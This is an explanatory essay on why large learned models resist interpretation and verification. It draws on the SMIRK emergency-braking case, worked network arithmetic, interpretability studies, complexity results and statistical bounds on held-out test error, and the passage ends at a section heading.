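# Why large learned models are hard to interpret and verify, and what can be reasoned about instead

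## What is a learned model, and what would show that it is correct?

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an algorithm fitted to examples. Programmers write the fitting procedure and the arithmetic that uses the numbers, but nobody writes the numbers themselves. Such models sort photographs, read X-rays, translate text and run chatbots. Engineers call the numbers parameters, or weights, and a large model has from millions to about a trillion of them. Nobody can work out what the software will do by looking at that many numbers, or try every possible input. So people who have to trust a model rely on indirect evidence, mainly its training data and its score on examples kept out of training. How strong that evidence is depends on what "correct" means.

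### A rule and a network in the same car

Emergency braking is a useful example because one system can contain both kinds of software. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car on a country road when the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

Part of SMIRK is a rule that a person wrote. The radar measures the distance to an object and the speed at which the gap is closing. The software divides distance by speed to get the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If this time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image on for further analysis. Every part of the rule has a reason. The division is basic physics, and the four-second threshold came from an earlier system. The team checked that threshold against braking distances at different speeds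 (at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds). The rule can still fail, for instance when somebody suddenly breaks into a run, but a reviewer can identify the assumption that failed, work out the consequences and change the rule.

Time to collision does not distinguish a person from a traffic cone, and braking hard for a cone is dangerous too. To tell them apart, SMIRK uses an off-the-shelf neural network called YOLOv5s, which has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, stored in a file of about 14 megabytes. No line in that file deals with legs or faces. The only explanation for any one parameter's value is that, together with all the others, it made the errors on the training images small.

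### One forward pass by hand

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and one more parameter, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs x if it is positive and zero otherwise (University of Illinois lecture slides). SMIRK's detector uses a variant, Leaky ReLU, which outputs a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. Without such a function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

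Here is a made-up network small enough to run on paper. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its job is to flag an edge, a sharp change in brightness. It has two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

z = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

The network has nine parameters: four weights on the inputs, two constants in the hidden units (both zero here), two weights on the hidden units and the final −1. A positive z means "edge". For a bright pixel beside a dark one, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the first hidden unit gives h₁ = 0.7. The second receives −0.7, so h₂ = 0. The output is z = 1.4 + 0 − 1 = 0.4, which means an edge. For two similar pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, the same steps give z = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which means no edge. Many networks turn z into a probability with the sigmoid function,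 p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.60 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second.

A person chose the parameters in this example, but a learned model's parameters are set by training. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. SMIRK's detector uses binary cross-entropy, which for an output p is −ln(p) when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. If a person has labelled the pair (0.9, 0.2) as an edge, the loss on it is −ln(0.60), or 0.51. The training procedure uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

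With a step size of 0.1, the weights in the first hidden unit go from 1 and −1 to 1.072 and −0.984, and its constant goes from 0 to 0.080. Its weight in the output goes from 2 to 2.028, and the final constant goes from −1 to −0.960. The other four parameters don't change, because the second hidden unit was at zero. The probability rises to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.38.

The step also made a simple description of the network inaccurate. Before the step, the network flagged an edge whenever the two pixels differed by more than half, whichever was brighter. Now it flags (0.9, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.9), an unintended result of training on one example that was brighter on the left. More varied examples would probably even this out, but would have other side effects. Borg and colleagues trained their detector for ten passes through the training images in batches of eight, and each batch adjusted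 the parameters in this way.

The number of parameters grows fast with the size of the network. If every input feeds every unit, a layer with n inputs and m units has (n + 1) × m parameters, so a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output already has 5,101. SMIRK's detector, at 7.5 million, is small by current standards. The French developer Mistral reports 119 billion parameters for its language model Small 4, from 2026, and 675 billion for Large 3 (Mistral, 2025). Gerke's *Large 4* and Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* both give a trillion for Large 4, from October 2026. Models of this type route each piece of text through only some of their parts, and the two sources differ on how many parameters Large 4 uses at a time (about 49 billion or 52 billion). Lautier puts the file at about 610 gigabytes even after compression.

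### Three piles of data and two meanings of "validation"

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can fit accidental features of those examples as well as general patterns. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. The training procedure fits the parameters to the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between models and settings, and the test set for the final measurement. The test set should play no part in any earlier choice.

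Borg and colleagues used about 80% of their development images for training and the remaining 27,843 for validation. They kept frames from the same video together so that near-identical pictures did not end up in both sets. They used the validation images to set a confidence threshold of 0.448, below which the system ignores a detection. Engineers who had not helped build the model ran the final test on 208,884 images showing simulated people who appeared nowhere in the development data.

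Any such dataset has a distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in it. This distribution is partly chosen, and it may differ from that of the inputs the model receives in use. In Sweden, adult men are 39% of the population and 57% of the people killed in the pedestrian accidents that the team used as a reference. The team made them 50% of the SMIRK data, to resemble the fatal accidents while raising the share of women for fairness. Any average score over these images is weighted by that mix.

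The word "validation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. To most engineers it means checking that a finished product is fit for its intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that for a physical device this can involve mechanical, chemical or biocompatibility tests. In machine learning, "validation data" usually means the data used to tune a model. The US medical regulator, the FDA, calls these "tuning data" in its glossary of AI terms, because "validation" already has a legal definition in its rules. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act instead uses "validation data" for data that help to tune a system and "testing data" for data used to evaluate it independently. Borg and colleagues use both senses in one paper, since they have a validation set and also follow a safety process in which validation means searching for hazardous situations that nobody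 had thought of. So "we validated the model" can mean either that someone picked a threshold or that someone established that the product is safe to use.

### What people mean by showing that a model is correct

Four different activities go by this name, and they support different conclusions.

One way to check a model is to follow its computation, as in the forward pass above. A person does the arithmetic and sees how the model produced the output. This takes one line for the braking rule and about a minute for the nine-parameter network. Strictly, it checks the model only on that input, but it shows more if the person comes to understand the pattern well enough to predict other outputs.

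Another approach is to prove that a property holds on all inputs. For the little network before its training step, we can prove that z is positive exactly when the two pixels differ by more than half. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and z = 2(x₁ − x₂) − 1, which is positive exactly when x₁ − x₂ is more than ½. The opposite case is symmetric. Together, the two cases cover all of the infinitely many pairs of brightnesses without any testing. After the training step the claim is false, as the pair (0.9, 0.5) shows. The proof is a small example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do on which inputs.

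The proof covers only the stated property. It doesn't show that "more than half" is a sensible definition of an edge. Similarly, the car can meet its requirements and still hit someone. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible frame every time, as required, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres a second.

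Another way to check a model is to measure its error on a sample. Within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector missed the pedestrian in 210 of roughly 152,000 final test images that contained one. It also produced 330 false detections, or 0.21 per hundred images, about twice what the requirements allowed. With a second network switched on to reject images unlike the training data, false detections fell to 23 and missed pedestrians rose to 2,972, and both figures met the requirements. These measurements show a trade-off that reading the parameters would not have revealed. Over all distances, the detector alone missed 4,255 pedestrians, and 4,126 of those were children, mostly more than 80 metres away and so outside the range that the requirements cover. The error figures are averages, so finding this pattern depended on someone thinking to count children separately.

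The last approach is to argue from how the model was made. Safety engineers have long done this with ordinary software. The car industry's main standard, ISO 26262, requires stricter development and checking practices as the risk level rises, as *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) explains, although some of its process requirements cannot apply to learned components. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues followed a newer procedure designed for machine learning, which requires 34 pieces of evidence, including data requirements, inspection records and a training log. A careful process is a reason to expect fewer faults, but it does not show that any particular fault is absent.

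The SMIRK team relied on measurement and process for the pedestrian detector, and did not attempt a proof because they considered testing much more mature for networks of this kind. They acknowledge that their models do not explain their outputs. This seems to fairly reflect the options, even for a network this small.

### Why nobody can fully specify "recognise a pedestrian"

A proof needs a specification, and so does a measurement, because somebody has to decide which outputs count as errors. For time to collision, the specification is the formula. There is no formula for recognising a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that rules capture everyday human categories only in part, and that people also need examples. For instance, "an upright figure with two legs" excludes a wheelchair user and someone in a long coat, but includes a shop dummy.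 We could add a rule for each exception, but the list would have no natural end. Even a perfect definition in words would describe people and roads, while the detector receives 752 by 480 pixels. A full specification would have to state which of all the possible arrangements of pixel values show a pedestrian.

SMIRK's requirements show what engineers do in practice. The main requirement is that the detector must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the time to collision is under four seconds, but it doesn't define "pedestrian". The team made this requirement testable by setting percentages, such as 93% accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7% missed within 50 metres. People sitting or lying on the road are out of scope.

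The labels were exact because the simulator that drew each figure also recorded which pixels belonged to it. The team still had to decide what counts as detecting a pedestrian, and they required the overlap between the network's box and the true box to be at least half of their combined area. In one image, a stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm had probably stretched the true box, and a reasonable detection scored 0.3 and counted as an error, even though braking would have been right.

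Partial specifications are still useful. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, which can rule out some false detections, and SMIRK has a hand-written check that pedestrians do not fly. Such rules exclude some wrong answers without defining the right ones. This is a problem for ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers can specify every function completely. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes from earlier work that if engineers cannot fully specify perception except by pointing to a training set, they cannot fully verify it either, and testing it stays incomplete.

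One response to the lack of a written specification is to use data in its place. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects a training set as an adequate substitute for a specification. The objection seems right to the extent that a specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a set of labelled images defines the right answer only for the images in it.

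## Why can a person not follow how a large model reaches its outputs?

A person cannot follow how a large model reaches its outputs partly because it has so many parameters, which is the usual explanation. Mistral's Large 4 uses roughly 50 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 1,600 years to calculate the next piece. But a national phone book also contains hundreds of millions of digits, and people have no trouble understanding it because they can look up one line and ignore the rest. Size is an obstacle only in combination with other causes: people can hold few variables in mind at once, the units of a network change one another's effects, and a single unit often doesn't represent anything in particular. These causes call for different remedies, and some of the causes also affect small models.

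### How much a person can hold in mind

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation by hand, from the input and parameters to the output, in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the time people would tolerate varies by only a few orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size rather than its type. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is not simulatable if it has 100,000 inputs, while a very small network is. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models are inherently interpretable and networks are not.

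A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input. Each answer determines the next question, until a "leaf" at the end of the branch gives the output. The tree's size can mean the number of questions along one branch or the total number of leaves. An evenly balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 questions for any one input, so a single decision is easy to follow, but nobody could understand the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable model types, limits the depth of its trees to keep them understandable and also tries a method that searches for the smallest tree.

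Someone who spent 1,600 years doing every step of the arithmetic would also have little idea what a different input would have produced. To predict that, they would need to understand how the parts affect one another, and people are surprisingly bad at this. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) showed people bar graphs and asked them to complete written descriptions of how the variables interacted. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third variable, and a four-way interaction adds a fourth.

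Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. There were only 30 participants, but they were academics, whom one would expect to do well. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) gives a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The result fits separate research on memory. *The Magical Mystery Four* reviews that research and puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at three to five meaningful items.

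Halford and colleagues found the limit of about four using problems that people could not easily break into smaller ones. But an accountant can check a thousand entries, because each is right or wrong regardless of the others. So the limit matters for understanding a model to the extent that a person has to consider many of its parts together.

### Does it help people to see the model?

If readability is useful, it should help people do something, such as predict a model's output or notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some could see the model's coefficients,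 meaning the dollars it adds for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so nearly all the differences in behaviour must have come from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve new ones. People with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing its output, so it was easier to simulate in practice as well as in theory. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

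The last two apartments were unusual. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients moved less far from this inflated price than people who did not, even though they could have worked out the problem from the bathroom coefficient. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, but people who saw the coefficients made larger errors about the true price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave very similar results.

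Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload made people who saw a model's coefficients worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the odd apartments, and in that group the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients nearly vanished. The coefficients therefore seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

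An engineer with a week to study a model is better placed to follow it than a layperson doing a short online task, but the model in these experiments was a sum of at most eight terms. The people who could best predict its outputs were also no better than others at noticing its errors.

### Units that change one another's effects

In the apartment model, a bathroom adds the same amount to the prediction regardless of the apartment's other features, so a reader can check the terms one at a time. The same method would work for eight hundred terms, though it would take longer than for eight. Checking terms one at a time no longer works when a model has hidden units.

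A ReLU unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. When a unit switches, the weights in that sum change. The network therefore divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear formula in each.

The nine-parameter edge detector had two regions before its training step. Both hidden units switched where the two pixels were equally bright, so the earlier proof needed only two cases. The training step moved one of these boundaries and created a third region, a strip in which the right-hand pixel is slightly brighter and both units are on. In that strip, z is about 0.174x₁ + 0.004x₂ − 0.798. An exact description of the network has to include this formula, even though it doesn't match any familiar idea of an edge.

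The number of regions can grow very fast. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum for one layer of n units on d inputs:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Each unit switches along a flat boundary, and the formula gives the most parts into which n such boundaries can cut the space. For example, two lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 parts. A network with five inputs, fifty units and one output has only 351 parameters but can have up to 2,369,936 regions. With ten inputs, the limit rises to about 13.4 billion.

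Extra layers can multiply the regions further. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to folding a sheet of paper, because a pattern the next layer adds to the folded sheet appears in several places once the sheet is unfolded. For example, two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1: 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Feeding the output into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce a zigzag with 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer could produce at most 21 from one input.

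These are maximums, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies networks with random parameters. For a network with d inputs and N units, where N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)ᵈ/d! under certain conditions. The value of T depends on how strongly the units respond to changes in the input and on how spread out their constants are. Unlike the maximum, this bound does not grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the input space. The count began near N²/2 and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with the 2⁶⁰ combinations of "on" and "off" that 60 units could have.

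A network gets a huge number of regions only if its units switch on and off many times as the input changes. This requires either large or very well-coordinated parameters, and training does not seem to reach such parameters easily. Even when networks were trained on random labels, which should favor complexity, the number of regions stayed about the same.

This is only a limited help to a human reader, because for a thousand units on ten inputs, Nᵈ/d! is still about 3 × 10²³. If a network has fewer units than inputs, as the 60-unit digit network does, the bound is 2 to the power of N, which rules nothing out. The number of regions is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a reader gets lost when the regions follow no pattern that anyone can put into words. The zigzag has 1,024 pieces, but "it goes up and down 512 times at equal intervals" describes it completely.

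### Units that stand for several things

Perhaps a reader could ignore the formulas and describe each unit in words, such as "this one detects wheels". Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of this kind. He warns that even linear models can fall short of this. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

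Another problem is that many units in a network respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so it would be wrong to call it a "cat detector" or a "car detector".

One likely reason is that the world contains more things worth representing than a network has units, and most of them are absent from any given image, so they can share units. Suppose a network has only two units (which can take negative values) to represent cats, cars and clocks. It could use the pair (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a clock, which are three arrows at equal angles. To test for a cat, a later unit multiplies the current pair by the cat pair, number by number, adds the results and applies ReLU. The sum is 1 for a cat, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and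 −0.5 for a car or a clock, which ReLU turns into zero. So two units can represent three things, provided that those things rarely appear together. If a cat and a car are both present, the pair is (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car tests each give only 0.5 instead of 1.

Someone who sees only the first unit's value of −0.5 can't tell a car from a clock, because the information is in the two units together. In a large network, it may be spread over thousands of units, and researchers try to separate it by training more readable replacement networks.

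### What it costs to explain one output

A computer can easily do 50 billion multiplications, so we might use one to find an explanation short enough for a person to read. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to find such explanations for different types of model. They consider models whose inputs and output are all yes or no, and define several questions about a single decision.

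Suppose a loan model gives 3 points for having a job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with a job and a home, but no savings or guarantor, gets 5 points, so the model approves them.

- The minimum change required is the smallest number of inputs that one has to flip to change the output. Here it is one, because without the job the applicant has only 2 points.
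- A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. The job and the home together are a sufficient reason, but neither is enough alone. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is one question, and finding the smallest sufficient set is another.
- Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many settings of the others give a "yes". If we fix only the job, seven of the eight possible settings lead to approval.

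A computer can try all 16 combinations of four binary inputs, but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, so it needs a shortcut. For a linear model, it can find the fewest inputs to flip to change the output. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each favours the current output, then flips them in that order until the output changes. This works because each input's effect doesn't depend on the others.

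Flipping one input to a network may have no effect unless certain others flip too. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks can compute any logical formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". So a general method for answering questions about networks would also have to solve very hard logic problems.

The table shows their results. "Fast" means that the time grows as a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Nobody knows a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although a proposed answer is easy to check. The same is true of a coNP-complete problem, except that a counterexample is what is easy to check. Experts believe that problems marked Σ₂ᵖ or #P are harder still. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge.

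| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

This supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees, though in one case there is a tie. It doesn't rank linear models against trees, because the order depends on the task. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for trees, and is NP-complete even for a single ordinary decision tree, while counting completions is harder for linear models.

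All the hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, so a network does not need to be deep for these problems to be hard. A finer analysis of the minimum change finds a difference in difficulty between networks with six layers and networks with 36, but only for a restricted type of network and under an unproven assumption.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their results concern the worst case. "NP-complete" means no known method is fast on every network. Many networks may still be easy to analyze, and later verification work takes advantage of this.

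### Small models that are hard and large ones that are easy

Later results make it clearer that the number of parameters is not what makes a model hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. They used the same questions and added Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over combinations of the others.

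They found that two linear models, each easy to explain alone, are enough to make the minimum change problem NP-complete. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Suppose each input decides whether to include one number in a total. One linear model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,000, and the other outputs yes if it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 1,000, so determining whether that can ever happen means solving subset sum.

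With trees, by contrast, four of the five questions have fast methods if the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. The running time of these methods grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each, so three trees with 100 leaves each take about a million steps, while 100 trees with two leaves each take about 10³⁰. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. Explanations are then faster to compute, but a person might well find the shallow trees easier to read.

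Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found something similar in models that many people regard as readable. An additive model computes a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can look at the curves one by one. If every input takes values from a short fixed list, a computer can quickly find the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason, whatever produces the curves. If the inputs can be any number in a range, it can still do so quickly for splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials), but not if each curve comes from a neural network or from many small trees. The computer needs the highest and lowest points of each curve, and a few units can produce many peaks, as the zigzag above shows.

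How hard an explanation is to compute also depends on what counts as a good one, and more relevant explanations can be harder. A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the other inputs, including settings that never occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A few pixels may be enough to determine the answer among real digits, but not if the rest of the image can show a cat. Considering only realistic images seems sensible, but it requires a second model to recognise them, and that model will often be a neural network. Explaining the tree's decision then becomes as hard as explaining the second model, and a task that was fast becomes NP-hard.

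By contrast, a linear model with a million inputs is too long for anyone to read, but a computer can find the minimum change by sorting a million numbers. Whether an explanation is easy for a computer to find depends on how the model's parts combine, on the question and on the permitted inputs. Size still determines how long the calculation takes and whether a person could do it.

### The case for using simpler models

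In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues for avoiding networks that are this hard to follow when the stakes are high. She mainly objects to explanations that people add to a complex model afterwards. Such an explanation is in effect a second, simpler model. We could use it in place of the first if the two always agreed, but when they disagree, it gives people a false account of their own case.

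Rudin also denies that simple models are generally less accurate than complex ones when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It may use more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin expects such cases to be common because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

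For example, the two-feature and eight-feature models in the apartment experiments were almost equally accurate, both explaining 82% of the variation in prices. Being able to read a model can also expose faults that its accuracy score would miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given patients with asthma less treatment and put them in danger. Held-out data from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern, so testing the model on it would not have revealed the fault.

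Other evidence on tabular data is less favourable to Rudin. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that ensembles of trees did better than neural networks on medium-sized tables. That is a reason to avoid networks, but an ensemble of hundreds of trees is not simple either. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) have reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a large pre-trained network beats the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A simple model may therefore be less accurate, by an amount that depends on the dataset.

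Fitting a simple model alongside a complex one and comparing them takes little effort, and it seems fair to expect this of anyone who wants to use a complex model for bail or loan decisions. But a simple model may not help everyone. In the apartment experiments, laypeople who saw the coefficients were worse at noticing an obvious fault. An auditor who goes through the model looking for faults has a much better chance of finding them, as in the pneumonia case.

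Rudin's argument is weakest for images and language. The brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a person's age or income. No short list of rules comes close to recognising pedestrians from pixels or translating text. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that explain each output by showing similar parts of training images, such as a bird's head that resembles the one in the new image. This makes the last step readable, but a conventional network still determines what counts as similar, and a person can't follow how it does that.

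Defenders of complex models can point out that people fail these tests too. Lipton notes that human decision-makers are not transparent in any of the senses he defines, and that their explanations of their own decisions probably do not describe how their brains work. This is a fair argument against demanding full transparency everywhere, but a weaker one for giving up a readable model that performs just as well.

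### Training a network to be readable

For images and language, a middle way is to keep the network but train it so that people can follow more of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing nearly all of the parameters to be zero, so that each unit had connections to only a few others. This addresses the problem of interaction, because a person can keep in mind the few things each unit depends on, and the problem of mixed meanings, because each unit is less able to combine unrelated signals.

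Researchers trained small sparse models on computer code and gave them simple tasks. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The researchers then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. One of the remaining units detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. A later component used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. A person can read this mechanism from start to finish and predict what it will do. Among models with similar accuracy on text, the parts needed for such tasks were about one-sixteenth as large in the sparse models as in ordinary ones.

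At a fixed size, setting more parameters to zero made the models easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. A programmer could also solve the tasks they studied with a few lines of code, so it's unclear whether equally neat mechanisms exist for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

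## What does a score on held-out data prove?

Even if nobody can follow how a large model reaches its outputs, we can run it and count its mistakes. We can't run it on every input, so we count mistakes on a sample. That sample can prove a good deal about the model's average error, however large or complicated the model is, but much less about failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Why nobody can test every input

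A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each number can take 256 values, so there are about 10^362,507 possible images. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible passages of 100 tokens. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26 tests.

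Spreading the tests out evenly doesn't help much. We need 100 points to put one every hundredth of the way along a line, and 10²⁰ points for the same spacing in a ten-dimensional cube. An image has 150,528 dimensions. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth in the number of points the curse of dimensionality.

In so many dimensions, random images are also almost equally far from one another. If we scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and choose them at random, the distance between two images is nearly always within half a unit of 158.4. The closest of a million tested images would then be almost as far from a new one as the most distant, so a tester could not argue that a new random image is safe because the model handled a similar one.

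The usual reply is that real inputs fill only a tiny part of this space. Random pixels look like static, not like a photograph of a country road. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, if a simulator draws street scenes from 20 settings, such as the pedestrian's height and the angle of the sun, its images vary in only 20 ways.

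This helps explain how a model can learn anything from a million images. Exhaustive testing is still impossible, because 20 settings with ten values each give 10²⁰ scenes. Nobody can specify exactly which images are realistic, either, any more than they can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

### Why the size of the model does not matter

A finished model's true error rate is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn test example wrong. Testing it on n independent examples is therefore like flipping a biased coin n times to estimate the bias. The accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on how the model came to have that error rate.

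Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. For any margin ε,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If we are willing to be wrong with probability δ, we can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. With 10,000 examples, the margin is √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 5% of those examples wrong, we can conclude that its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%. A range calculated this way misses the true error rate for at most one test set in twenty.

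The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the size of the input space, so it applies equally to the nine-parameter edge detector and to a language model with a trillion parameters. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so its margin is much wider than necessary when errors are rare. SMIRK's detector missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images, or 0.14%. If those images were independent, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.35 percentage points, while a calculation that accounts for the low error rate gives about 0.02.

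But they weren't independent, because many were frames from the same video. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. In the extreme case where all frames in a video give the same result, the n in the formula is the number of videos, so 1,000 videos would give a margin of 4.3 points however many frames each one had.

The result is also only an average. If 100 of the 10,000 test images show wheelchair users, the margin for that group is about 14 points, so a model could fail badly on them without the test proving it. The average also applies only to the distribution the test examples came from, which often differs from the distribution of inputs in use.

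### Choosing the best of many models

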